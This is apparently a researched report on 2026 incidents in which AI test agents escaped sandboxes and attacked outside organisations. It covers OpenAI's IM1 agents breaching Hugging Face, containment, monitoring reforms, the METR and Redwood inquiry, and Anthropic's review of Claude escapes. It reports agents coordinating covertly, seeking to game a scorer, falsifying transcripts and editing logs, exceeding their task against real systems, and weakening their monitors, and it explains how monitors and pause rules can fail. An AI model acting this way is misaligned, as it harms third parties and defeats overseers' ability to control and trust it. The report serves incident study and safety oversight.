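Responders first stopped the active ExploitGym runs and disabled the test throughout the research environment. By 20 July they had blocked new runs and removed ExploitGym from the company's index of evaluations.

In the first hours of 20 July they stopped six groups of programs that the agents had started, disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

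OpenAI cut network access on the same day. It initially denied all outgoing traffic from the research sandboxes, required a stronger sandbox for every workload, and blocked access to the package server, which it later removed from that environment. Cutting the connections before or while stopping the runs would have been safer, because any run the stop missed would have kept a route to the outside until the connections were cut.

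The responders also wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew to be compromised, and began a full rebuild of the affected cluster (a group of linked machines), including its database and storage. A quick clean-up would have been risky, because agents can use what earlier agents left behind even when the earlier ones are no longer running. In a separate test run on 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access.

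By 23 July, all workloads involving IM1's family had reportedly been shut down, and OpenAI had locked the corresponding weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference (running the trained model) for IM1 and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the family.

OpenAI does not explain what remained to be stopped on 25 July if every workload had ended two days earlier. Perhaps staff stopped the workloads they knew about on 23 July, and a wider order on 25 July included the derivatives. Whatever the explanation, the checkpoint found on 29 July shows that the inventory was still incomplete ten days after the alert.

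OpenAI kept the weights but moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. It also began to rekey the checkpoints, which normally means encrypting them again with new keys. Ordinary users could not reach them, but investigators could still run the model under controlled conditions. ExploitGym stayed off, and even lower-risk cybersecurity tests could not resume automatically. Each workload would need its own approval, limits on its environment and network access, and monitoring. Decisions about the company's wider training programme, including a pause in reinforcement learning, came later.

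### Why a model family is harder to shut down than a process

An administrator can usually end a running process with one command, but a model family is a collection of files, and anyone with the right access and hardware can start a new process from any of them. Developers save many checkpoints during training and often keep copies in several places. They may also train further models from a checkpoint, which creates more checkpoints.

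Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training run saved 30 checkpoints, that developers used them to build four derivative models with 10 checkpoints each, and that every checkpoint exists in three places. The responders have to find

(30 + 4 × 10) × 3 = 210 files

If searchers have a 99 per cent chance of finding each of the 210 files, and the chances are independent, they have about a 12 per cent chance (0.99²¹⁰) of finding them all. In practice the chances are not independent, because a good inventory would reveal most of the files at once, and a team that forgot to register its work might leave several unlisted. The calculation still shows why "we shut down everything we knew about" is a weak assurance. Rarely used checkpoints are particularly easy to miss because they produce little activity for monitoring tools to detect.

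Some descendants share no files with the original. Developers can train a new model on the outputs of an older one, a method called distillation, and the new model may pick up some of the older one's behaviors. To find such models, the responders need a record of which models' outputs each model was trained on. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive recorded every agent's descent automatically, but a company with many research teams has to build such a record itself and keep it up to date before anything goes wrong.

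Shutting down IM1 was easier for OpenAI because only a small number of its staff, and no customers, used it. The shutdown interrupted research but not a public service. A developer that had to withdraw a widely used model and all its derivatives in the same way would face far more pressure to leave some of them running.

### How long each step took

The times in OpenAI's table allow fairly exact calculations. The table omits the internal team's observation and the June alert, and the report's text gives no time of day for either, so figures for those two are in whole days.

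| From | To | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| First note on the message board, 12 May, 17:06 | First stop order, 19 July, 17:37 | 68 days |
| Internal team notices the board, about 26 May | First stop order | About 54 days |
| Alert of 27 June | Breach of Hugging Face, 11 July, 04:38 | 14 days |
| Alert of 27 June | First stop order | 22 days |
| Renewed internet access, 8 July, 00:06 | Breach of Hugging Face | 76 hours 32 minutes |
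| Breach of Hugging Face | Alert of 19 July, 12:03 | 199 hours 25 minutes |
| Alert of 19 July | First stop order | 5 hours 34 minutes |

About 205 hours passed between the breach and the first stop order, and for 97 per cent of that time no alert led anyone to stop the test. A faster response on 19 July would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents had finished there six days earlier. The best opportunities to act were the 14 days after the June alert and the 76 hours after the agents got back online.

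In the last five and a half hours, the agents' actions affected OpenAI's own systems. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. They gained control of an underlying machine at 15:59 and created a new administrator account at 16:48. Stopping the test within an hour of the alert would probably have prevented all three events.

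### Why the warnings did not lead to a stop

OpenAI had the important facts long before it acted on them. A team saw the message board in May, and responders identified it again on 27 June. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board or its significance.

The company's explanation is partly organisational. OpenAI argues that behaviour like this does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. On 5 July, for example, the responders treated the problem as a compromised server, found the flaw and fixed it. Apparently nobody who could have kept the tests switched off was asking why agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, which was a question about the model's behaviour.

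Another cause was that OpenAI had not applied its automated monitors to the evaluations in which the breach happened. It already used them to read models' chains of thought, mostly for internal coding work and for many of its main training runs. OpenAI accepted more blame in its August post than in its technical report from the same month. The report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the post says they "should have".

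Outside observers were harsher. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) called the monitoring inadequate and stressed that OpenAI did not learn of the breach for a week. In July, before the technical report appeared, thezvi's newsletter post *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* described "a total lack of oversight". That turned out to be too simple, because a monitoring tool had raised an alert in June. People investigated it, understood much of what was happening and let the test continue, so more monitoring alone would not have fixed the problem.

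Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, made a different objection. She argued that talk of "rogue" AI confuses autonomy with faulty reward functions in a system that people had directed at a task and given access to tools. OpenAI's findings partly support her, since some of the tasks it set the agents may be impossible, and during training it had sometimes rewarded earlier versions for getting around restrictions. But even if the test and the training were mainly at fault, someone still had to stop the agents.

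Outsiders cannot easily check the account of the missed warnings. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to reconstruct the agents' behaviour, but Forlini reports that the company limited their inquiry to 7–13 July. That period excludes the observation in May, the decision on 27 June and all of the containment. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more alarming than the incident. More may come out through legal channels, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that 15 state attorneys general asked the company for more details and that Alabama's issued a subpoena.

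### The revised procedure

OpenAI's August plan adds a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol is to define severity levels, each with a required response, and list the behaviours that staff must escalate. Examples include trying to get past a boundary, coordinating without authorisation between agents or between runs, and circumventing another company's security controls. The behaviour observed in May would have fit at least the first two.

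Under the plan, OpenAI also aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes when a chain-of-thought monitor flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the person paged may end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively rule the alert a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In the technical report, staff are responsible for this pause, although CyberScoop describes it as automatic. OpenAI was still building tools to end a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

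Under the new rule, a test must be paused unless the responders can prove that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. The new rule would have required a pause, because the alert was genuine and the responders could not have proved otherwise. On 19 July, even allowing the full 30 minutes for notification and another 30 for a decision, the pause would have been due at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets.

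To deal with the problem of 5 July, OpenAI says it will settle who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. Restart approval matters because restarting was the more harmful mistake in July. Under the protocol, someone would have had to approve the resumption of 7 July, although this helps only if the approver also hears what other teams have seen. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, in September the company added a route for researchers to report misalignment to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company's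 Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

The procedure depends heavily on how staff or software grade an alert, because a 30-minute limit has no effect unless an incident triggers it. In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which coding agents doing ordinary engineering work had weakened the systems that monitored them. Neither run stopped automatically. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that neither case received the top severity rating, P0, the only one that pages the security team immediately.

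### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

In August, OpenAI claimed that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, gives more detail, describing several layers of automated monitoring followed by a human response. Simple classifiers first check a model's internal activity for warning patterns. A second model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent can read the whole transcript before the system alerts a person.

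OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded incident through it. The alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

These two figures are consistent only if they refer to a later escape than the first one in OpenAI's own table. Agents reached an outside website at 00:06 on 8 July. An alert 30 minutes later would have come 76 hours before the breach at 04:38 on 11 July, and OpenAI would hardly claim a margin of 30 hours if it had 76. Thirty hours before the breach was 22:38 on 9 July, and the technical report does describe an agent getting onto the internet late that night. So either OpenAI counts the escape from 9 July, or the monitors did not react to the contact on 8 July. The claim of "more than a day" holds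 under both readings, but the second would mean that the monitors missed almost two days of activity.

A more serious weakness is that OpenAI, by its own account, used hindsight after the incident to make the monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. Replaying the same records therefore confirms that the monitors can recognise this incident, but it is weak evidence about whether they would recognise the next one. Diario TI's *OpenAI* also points out that the replay is the company's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation.

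Replaying one real incident also doesn't measure how often the monitors raise false alarms, and a monitor that triggers pauses needs to raise few of them as well as catch real incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitors check 20,000 harmless runs a day and wrongly page someone for one in every thousand. The responders would get 20 false pages a day, each with a 30-minute deadline, and might soon start dismissing pages without checking them carefully.

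The best evidence for the claim is the real escape of 20 September, because the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and nobody could have tuned the system to it in advance. The system also now covers the gap that mattered most in July. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship.

Some delay will remain. For the main training runs, the reviewing model checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI is moving towards a maximum of 30 minutes between checks. If every stage then took its full allowance, the wait before a pause would be

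30 (next check) + 30 (notification) + 30 (decision) = 90 minutes

That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took more than three days to get from the internet to Hugging Face's data. It might be too slow for a faster group. Once the agents could run code on one Hugging Face machine, they needed less than 13 hours to gain control across several of the company's clusters.

So OpenAI's monitors would quite probably have raised an alert in time. It is less certain that anyone would have stopped the test, because the claim is only that someone would have been paged, and the page of 27 June led to neither a pause nor a wider warning. The 30-minute rule is supposed to close that gap between an alert and a pause. In September, however, people responded quickly, but the run still did not end promptly. The automatic stop was unavailable, and halting the run by hand took roughly half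 as long as the wait between the alert and the first stop order in July.

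## The METR and Redwood investigation: how outsiders reconstructed what the agents did

Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents did in July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their report is also the best public evidence on whether the agents achieved more as a group than any of them could have alone.

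### Two days that became six

On 29 July the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI planned a single two-day visit but later invited the investigators back twice, mainly because the evidence they had received was incomplete.

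At first OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and part of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, the full board. On the second visit they checked how much of the attack those transcripts covered. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators found the agent responsible for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts contained about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

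For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the board, bringing the total to about 1,300. With the larger set, the same check traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that posted them, and six more to a likely author. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in this set produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity. The sample supports this conclusion, because if the true share were 95 per cent, a sample of 100 would contain at most one untraced message just 4 per cent of the time or so.

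The check works because the board and the transcripts are separate records, and OpenAI had selected only some of the transcripts. Anyone who receives evidence from the organisation they are investigating can do something similar if they also have a second, unfiltered record. The check made a large difference here. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts, so a two-day inquiry would have missed it.

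### Putting the evidence in order

The copy of the board held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to share. The investigators used fixed text patterns to sort the entries into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and then to group the messages into questions, results, ideas and so on. They decoded about three-quarters of the files but opened far fewer.

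Working out the order of events was harder, because the transcripts gave no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by asking its machine for the date, and spaced the steps in between evenly:

time = earlier known time + (steps since then ÷ steps between known times) × interval

In an invented example, an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 11:00 at step 320. The method estimates the time of step 230 as 10:00 + (30 ÷ 120) × 60 minutes, or 10:15. If one of the steps took 40 minutes, the estimate could be well off. OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times to check the method, which was accurate in most cases. It is good enough to show what happened on which morning, but less reliable for telling which of two agents had an idea first.

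Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), so no team could have read them all in six days. The investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to warn a person. The model rated each hit from 1 to 5. Other agents running on the same model read the top hits and a random sample of the rest, investigated some further and wrote reports. The investigators then read excerpts themselves, but they did not have time to read much of the output of several searches. They used roughly $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models), or about $300 per transcript.

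The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers but could not run IM1, the prototype behind most of the activity. OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either. The investigators therefore could not use resampling or any other experiment to test their findings about IM1's motives, which rest on what its agents wrote.

### What the agents were after

Within three hours of the board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. When the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in, some only briefly.

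Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on IM1 and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. Determining whether IM1's agents were more likely to join would also require knowing how many agents OpenAI started on each model.

The agents' motive is the most surprising finding. Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to work out the correct answer to any task without solving it. They avoided relying on it because, after reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face largely to learn about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the scorer would already have accepted their answers.

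The figures behind this finding are less certain than the finding itself. An AI model tagged the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' runs. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or runs was the main motive for about 30. The investigators say the two motives were often hard to separate, and they did not inspect the tags in detail.

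The test itself contributed to this. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, and agents with impossible tasks had the most reason to look for a way to cheat. By OpenAI's figures, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved. If 30 per cent were impossible, that would be about 269 tasks, so the scorer had already accepted at least 71 answers that cannot have come from the intended flaw. A developer could have noticed this before July by comparing the estimated number of impossible tasks with the number never solved.

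The group clearly outperformed its members in one respect. An agent's run normally ended when it submitted its answer, so no agent, however capable, could learn alone how the scorer reacted. Some agents near the end of their budgets arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board after they had submitted, at the risk of failing their own task. Wijk and colleagues think a single long-running agent would probably have fallen short of the group's other achievements, but they note that confirming this would take further experiments. They saw no sign that the agents found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined, so some of the joint effort may have been wasted.

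The investigators searched for agents that tried to warn a person and found between three and six that considered it, but none that tried. Many agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task, so a developer can't count on agents to report one another. The attack also lost most of its force before anyone acted against it. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a week before OpenAI's first stop order, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but do not know what it was.

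### When the record itself is false

At least 96 of the transcripts (about 7 per cent) contained entries that did not match what had happened. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious trial. In the reasoning they saw, the agents aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

The 7 per cent figure is a minimum, because the search missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the board. A skilful falsification would also be harder to find than a crude trial. If the search caught only half of the affected transcripts, the true number would be 192, or about 15 per cent. Wijk and colleagues argue that large, well-hidden falsifications are unlikely, because they would then expect to find some of intermediate size too, and they found none. This is reasonable, though they assume that the agents' skill grew gradually.

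A few false entries in the 1,300 transcripts matter little for the main findings. Hundreds of agents clearly took part even if some lines are false, especially as the board shows the same thing. False entries matter more for a question about one agent at one moment, such as whether it copied a particular password. An investigator should not settle that from a single transcript.

| Record | Who produced it | Main weakness |
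|---|---|---|
| Message board | The agents | Agents had administrator access to the server before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July |
| Actions and results in transcripts | OpenAI's logging system | At least 96 transcripts contain false entries, and many have gaps |
| Chain of thought in transcripts | The model | It may leave out what drives the behaviour |
| Hugging Face's action log | The agents' logs, matched with the company's own | It shows actions but not the reasons for them |

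The agents' chain of thought proved more trustworthy than their actions. A search found no agents trying to manipulate their own reasoning text, even though a scorer that read whole transcripts would have seen that text. The investigators suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning. If so, the policy also helps investigators, because a model that isn't rewarded for making its reasoning look good has less reason to disguise it.

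The Darwin Gödel Machine showed why developers should keep logs where an agent cannot write. OpenAI's agents edited and deleted log files they could reach, but OpenAI later gave the investigators different logs, so the edits did not affect the evidence. Separate storage protected past entries, as far as anyone can tell up to 13 July.

A logging system could not guarantee that new entries were true, because it stores what a machine reports, and a machine under an agent's control can report falsely. A developer also needs a record from a different place, such as network equipment that the agent can't reach, to compare with the log. Copies should also be frequent. OpenAI copied the board the day after it began stopping the runs, and agents could have altered the board by then. The investigators saw failed attempts to delete messages and think that successful ones were unlikely, but cannot rule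 them out.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

Hugging Face, the target of the attack, also investigated it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. In a later, longer timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters. It had recovered the agents' logs from an outside sandbox they had used and matched them with records from its own platform.

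A person reading one action a minute would need 293 hours, or about 37 working days, to read them all. Hugging Face says its AI models did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from going to another firm. The company advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

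The METR and Redwood team met the same obstacle with GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI switched off the relevant safeguards for them. The victim of an attack may have no such arrangement with the provider of the model it wants to use.

The two reconstructions agree where they overlap. The transcripts show agents losing access to Hugging Face's systems on 13 July, the day the company says it cut them off. Hugging Face could not identify the model from its own evidence. It considered a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, but most of the agents were running on an unreleased prototype. The motive also could not be determined from server logs alone, because an agent downloading a private dataset looks the same whether it is seeking answers or clues about the scorer. Determining the motive required reading the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI held.

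### AI models as investigators

GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of assistant because agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they did not notice the assistant lying to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

They did catch ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. More subtly, the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review that analysis, said it might have *overstated* the concern because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

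This kind of bias probably makes the agents look better intentioned than they were, and the investigators add that it may also make them look more impressive and better organised. Both effects bear on the main findings, which rely on a model's judgement to different degrees. The number of messages comes from counting text. The figure of 700 attackers depends on a model's judgement of each transcript, but an attack on a company's servers is fairly easy to recognise. The findings about the agents' motives and how rarely they tried to deceive people depend most on the model's reading, so they deserve the most caution.

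A second reading by another developer's model would help, because that model would be less likely to miss the same things. Investigators could also plant transcripts with known falsifications. If they planted 50 and the model found 40, they would know that it caught about 80 per cent of falsifications of that kind, and could correct their totals. Neither precaution would reveal a type of falsification that nobody had thought to plant. Even so, Wijk and colleagues say that an inquiry like theirs would have been impossible in the time without AI help, and the amount of evidence they had to review supports that claim.

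### How independent was the inquiry?

OpenAI had a good deal of control over the investigation. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and of its response. The agreed period began on 26 June, although the press reported it as 7–13 July. It therefore included 27 June, when on-call staff let the test continue, but the seven questions did not cover that decision. The investigators also saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

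OpenAI could also redact anything not already public, except the scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report. It also commented on several drafts. Jackson and Ford had reason for their alarm at these limits.

The investigators respond mostly with disclosure. They accepted the free API credits but took no payment. Their report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. The report also marks many of the redactions. The statement gives the investigators some leverage over OpenAI, because they could have withheld it or worded it differently. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what is important. One marked redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used IM1, which is important for understanding why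 its agents behaved as they did.

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. Because access is voluntary, any investigator who hopes to be invited back will feel this pressure, even if unpaid. An inquiry that a regulator could order would largely avoid the problem.

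The report seems trustworthy on what the agents did, because the investigators pushed for better data and got it, and they published their own errors. It provides no independent evidence about why OpenAI did not stop the agents sooner. The report and OpenAI's own report are not separate confirmations of the same facts, because OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work and the investigators relied partly on OpenAI's timeline.

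### METR's proposal for finding causes

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate a model's tendencies after an incident. Six of the seven agreed questions resemble ones in the proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test contributed to the incident. The answer was useful because it explained why so many agents were looking for a way to cheat, although the question could have served mainly to shift blame from the model to ExploitGym.

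The agreement left out three topics from the proposal: whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. A developer needs answers to these questions about root causes before it can judge whether a related model is safe to run. OpenAI has offered its own explanation, but the outsiders' task did not include checking it.

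To answer these questions, investigators would need enough access to run two experiments, which reading more transcripts cannot replace. To find out when the behaviour arose, they would run the same test on checkpoints from successive stages of training and compare the results with what the model was being rewarded for at each stage. To find out whether the agents would have gone further, they would resample IM1 from points in the July transcripts, with the target or the likely harm changed.

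Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI for bringing them in early and call the exercise an excellent precedent. The inquiry is incomplete as a precedent for root-cause work, though. OpenAI still has IM1's weights, so the missing experiments could still be run if it allows them. METR has also made an agreement with Anthropic, whose review of its own test records is the next case.

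## Anthropic's review of its own test records: finding missed incidents and asking why the models acted

After OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar incidents. It found that Claude models had escaped from four hacking tests and got into the systems of real organisations. The earliest case dated from January 2026, and neither Anthropic nor the firm that built the tests had noticed any of them.

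The case fits because the models did far more than their developers had planned for. In each test, a model had to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and Anthropic expected it to succeed or fail inside that network. The fit is otherwise loose, because there was no parent system to outperform and the models used basic techniques that were no surprise. Scores would not have revealed the incidents either. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, ran out of time while still looking for the answer, so its run would have looked like an ordinary failure.

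### One configuration error, four incidents

Anthropic described the first three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) and added the fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026). An outside company, Irregular, had built all four tests. Anthropic told each model it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

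| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and copied and altered user records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security firm's database | The session timed out |
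| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system after its own target shut down | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's details | It used up its budget |

Each run involved a single agent and lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. After accidentally making its target unreachable, the Opus 4.6 checkpoint tried eight times to end the task, but another configuration error had disabled the command for doing so.

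### The first search and the transcripts it missed

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. That day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it immediately stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not detected anything.

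Anthropic halted the tests on a suspicion, before it knew whether any run had done harm. OpenAI's staff had let their test continue on 27 June despite having firmer evidence. But Anthropic's halt did not cover the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was running its own tests of Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, between 25 and 28 July. In one run, it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project.

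AISI found out much faster than Anthropic had. Its security monitoring flagged suspicious outgoing traffic on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and they stopped all related evaluations. But if Infobae's dates are right, the alert may have come days after the first unauthorised action.

Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents came from six runs, or about one in every 23,500. If reviewers had read one transcript in 20, the chance that their sample contained any of the six would have been

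1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26 per cent

The July search had a different weakness. Anthropic used an AI agent to find runs that could have had internet access, so that it could examine their transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling records for a planned review by METR. The set included the Opus 4.6 incident, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

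### What a scan of 481 million transcripts can rule out

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including all the records of its Frontier Red Team (the group that tests models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and the logs of helper agents. In the first stage, Anthropic searched for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9 per cent. Claude reviewed those in the second stage, a job that would have taken a person about 77 working years at one transcript a minute.

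The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring, because an incident like these would have had to slip past one of the two stages. How reassuring depends on how often the stages miss things:

share of incidents found = share flagged in stage one × share of those recognised in stage two

Anthropic has not published either figure. Finding all four known incidents is a weak test of the product. A scan that caught only 47 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about 5 per cent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The four also came from one company's test environment, and whoever designed the scan already knew what they looked like.

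The review's first stage would miss a run in which a script contacted an outside machine without printing the machine's address. In the second stage, Claude might accept a mistaken explanation in the transcript and overlook an incident. Comparing the transcripts with network logs would help with both problems.

Anthropic's review could not have found the AISI incident, which was at least as serious as some of the four incidents, because it happened in AISI's own tests. Other testers have to search their own records. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

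### Reading what the models wrote

Anthropic's researchers started with Mythos 5's chain of thought. Early in its run, the model met a defence against automated sign-ups and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then decided it was probably in a simulation. After that it explained away almost everything it saw. For example, when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

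This looks like an honest mistake, although a model's written reason may be a justification for a choice it had already made. What the model does or fails to do is safer evidence. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, whereas the internal research model ran such tests and reasoned about them for about 50,000 tokens, though it reached the wrong answer.

To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognised that it was acting on a real system, the researchers showed its tool results one at a time to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. In its output during the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified only about 1 per cent as such. For the internal research model, the figures were 66 per cent when the results were shown one at a time and 31 per cent in the original run.

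The gap for Mythos 5 is somewhat exaggerated. The researchers asked the fresh copies whether each result looked real, whereas nobody had asked the original, which ignored the question 27 per cent of the time. The original had also received some false information that the copies had not, namely Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access. Some doubt about realistic-looking evidence was therefore reasonable, but it should not have lasted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this statement left the model 99 per cent sure of a simulation, and that each realistic sign is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After five independent signs, the odds that the internet is real are

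(1 ÷ 99) × 3⁵ ≈ 2.5 to 1

or about 71 per cent. Real signs are not fully independent, since one elaborate simulation could produce them all. But Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, and its stated view hardly moved.

### Asking the models questions

The researchers also cut transcripts at chosen points and inserted a question, as though a person had interrupted the test. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in up to 88 per cent of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

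The model also admitted possible harm more often when the researchers described its answer as a private note (27 per cent of the time) than under ordinary questioning (13 per cent). When it admitted possible harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent.

Questioning worked better on Opus 4.7, which had correctly identified its target as a real company. It claimed to have permission in 75 per cent of its answers, apparently because it could reach the company's site from the test network and the name matched. But when the researchers asked who had given it permission, it answered every time that it had none.

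The weakness of asking a model why it acted is that the wording of the question changes the answer. A model that concedes under pointed questioning may be revealing what it knew all along, working the problem out for the first time, or just agreeing with the questioner. Anthropic still trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

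### Changing the evidence and running the model again

In resampling, the researchers reran the models many times, usually from edited transcripts, and counted what the models did. This avoids relying on a model's own account of its behavior.

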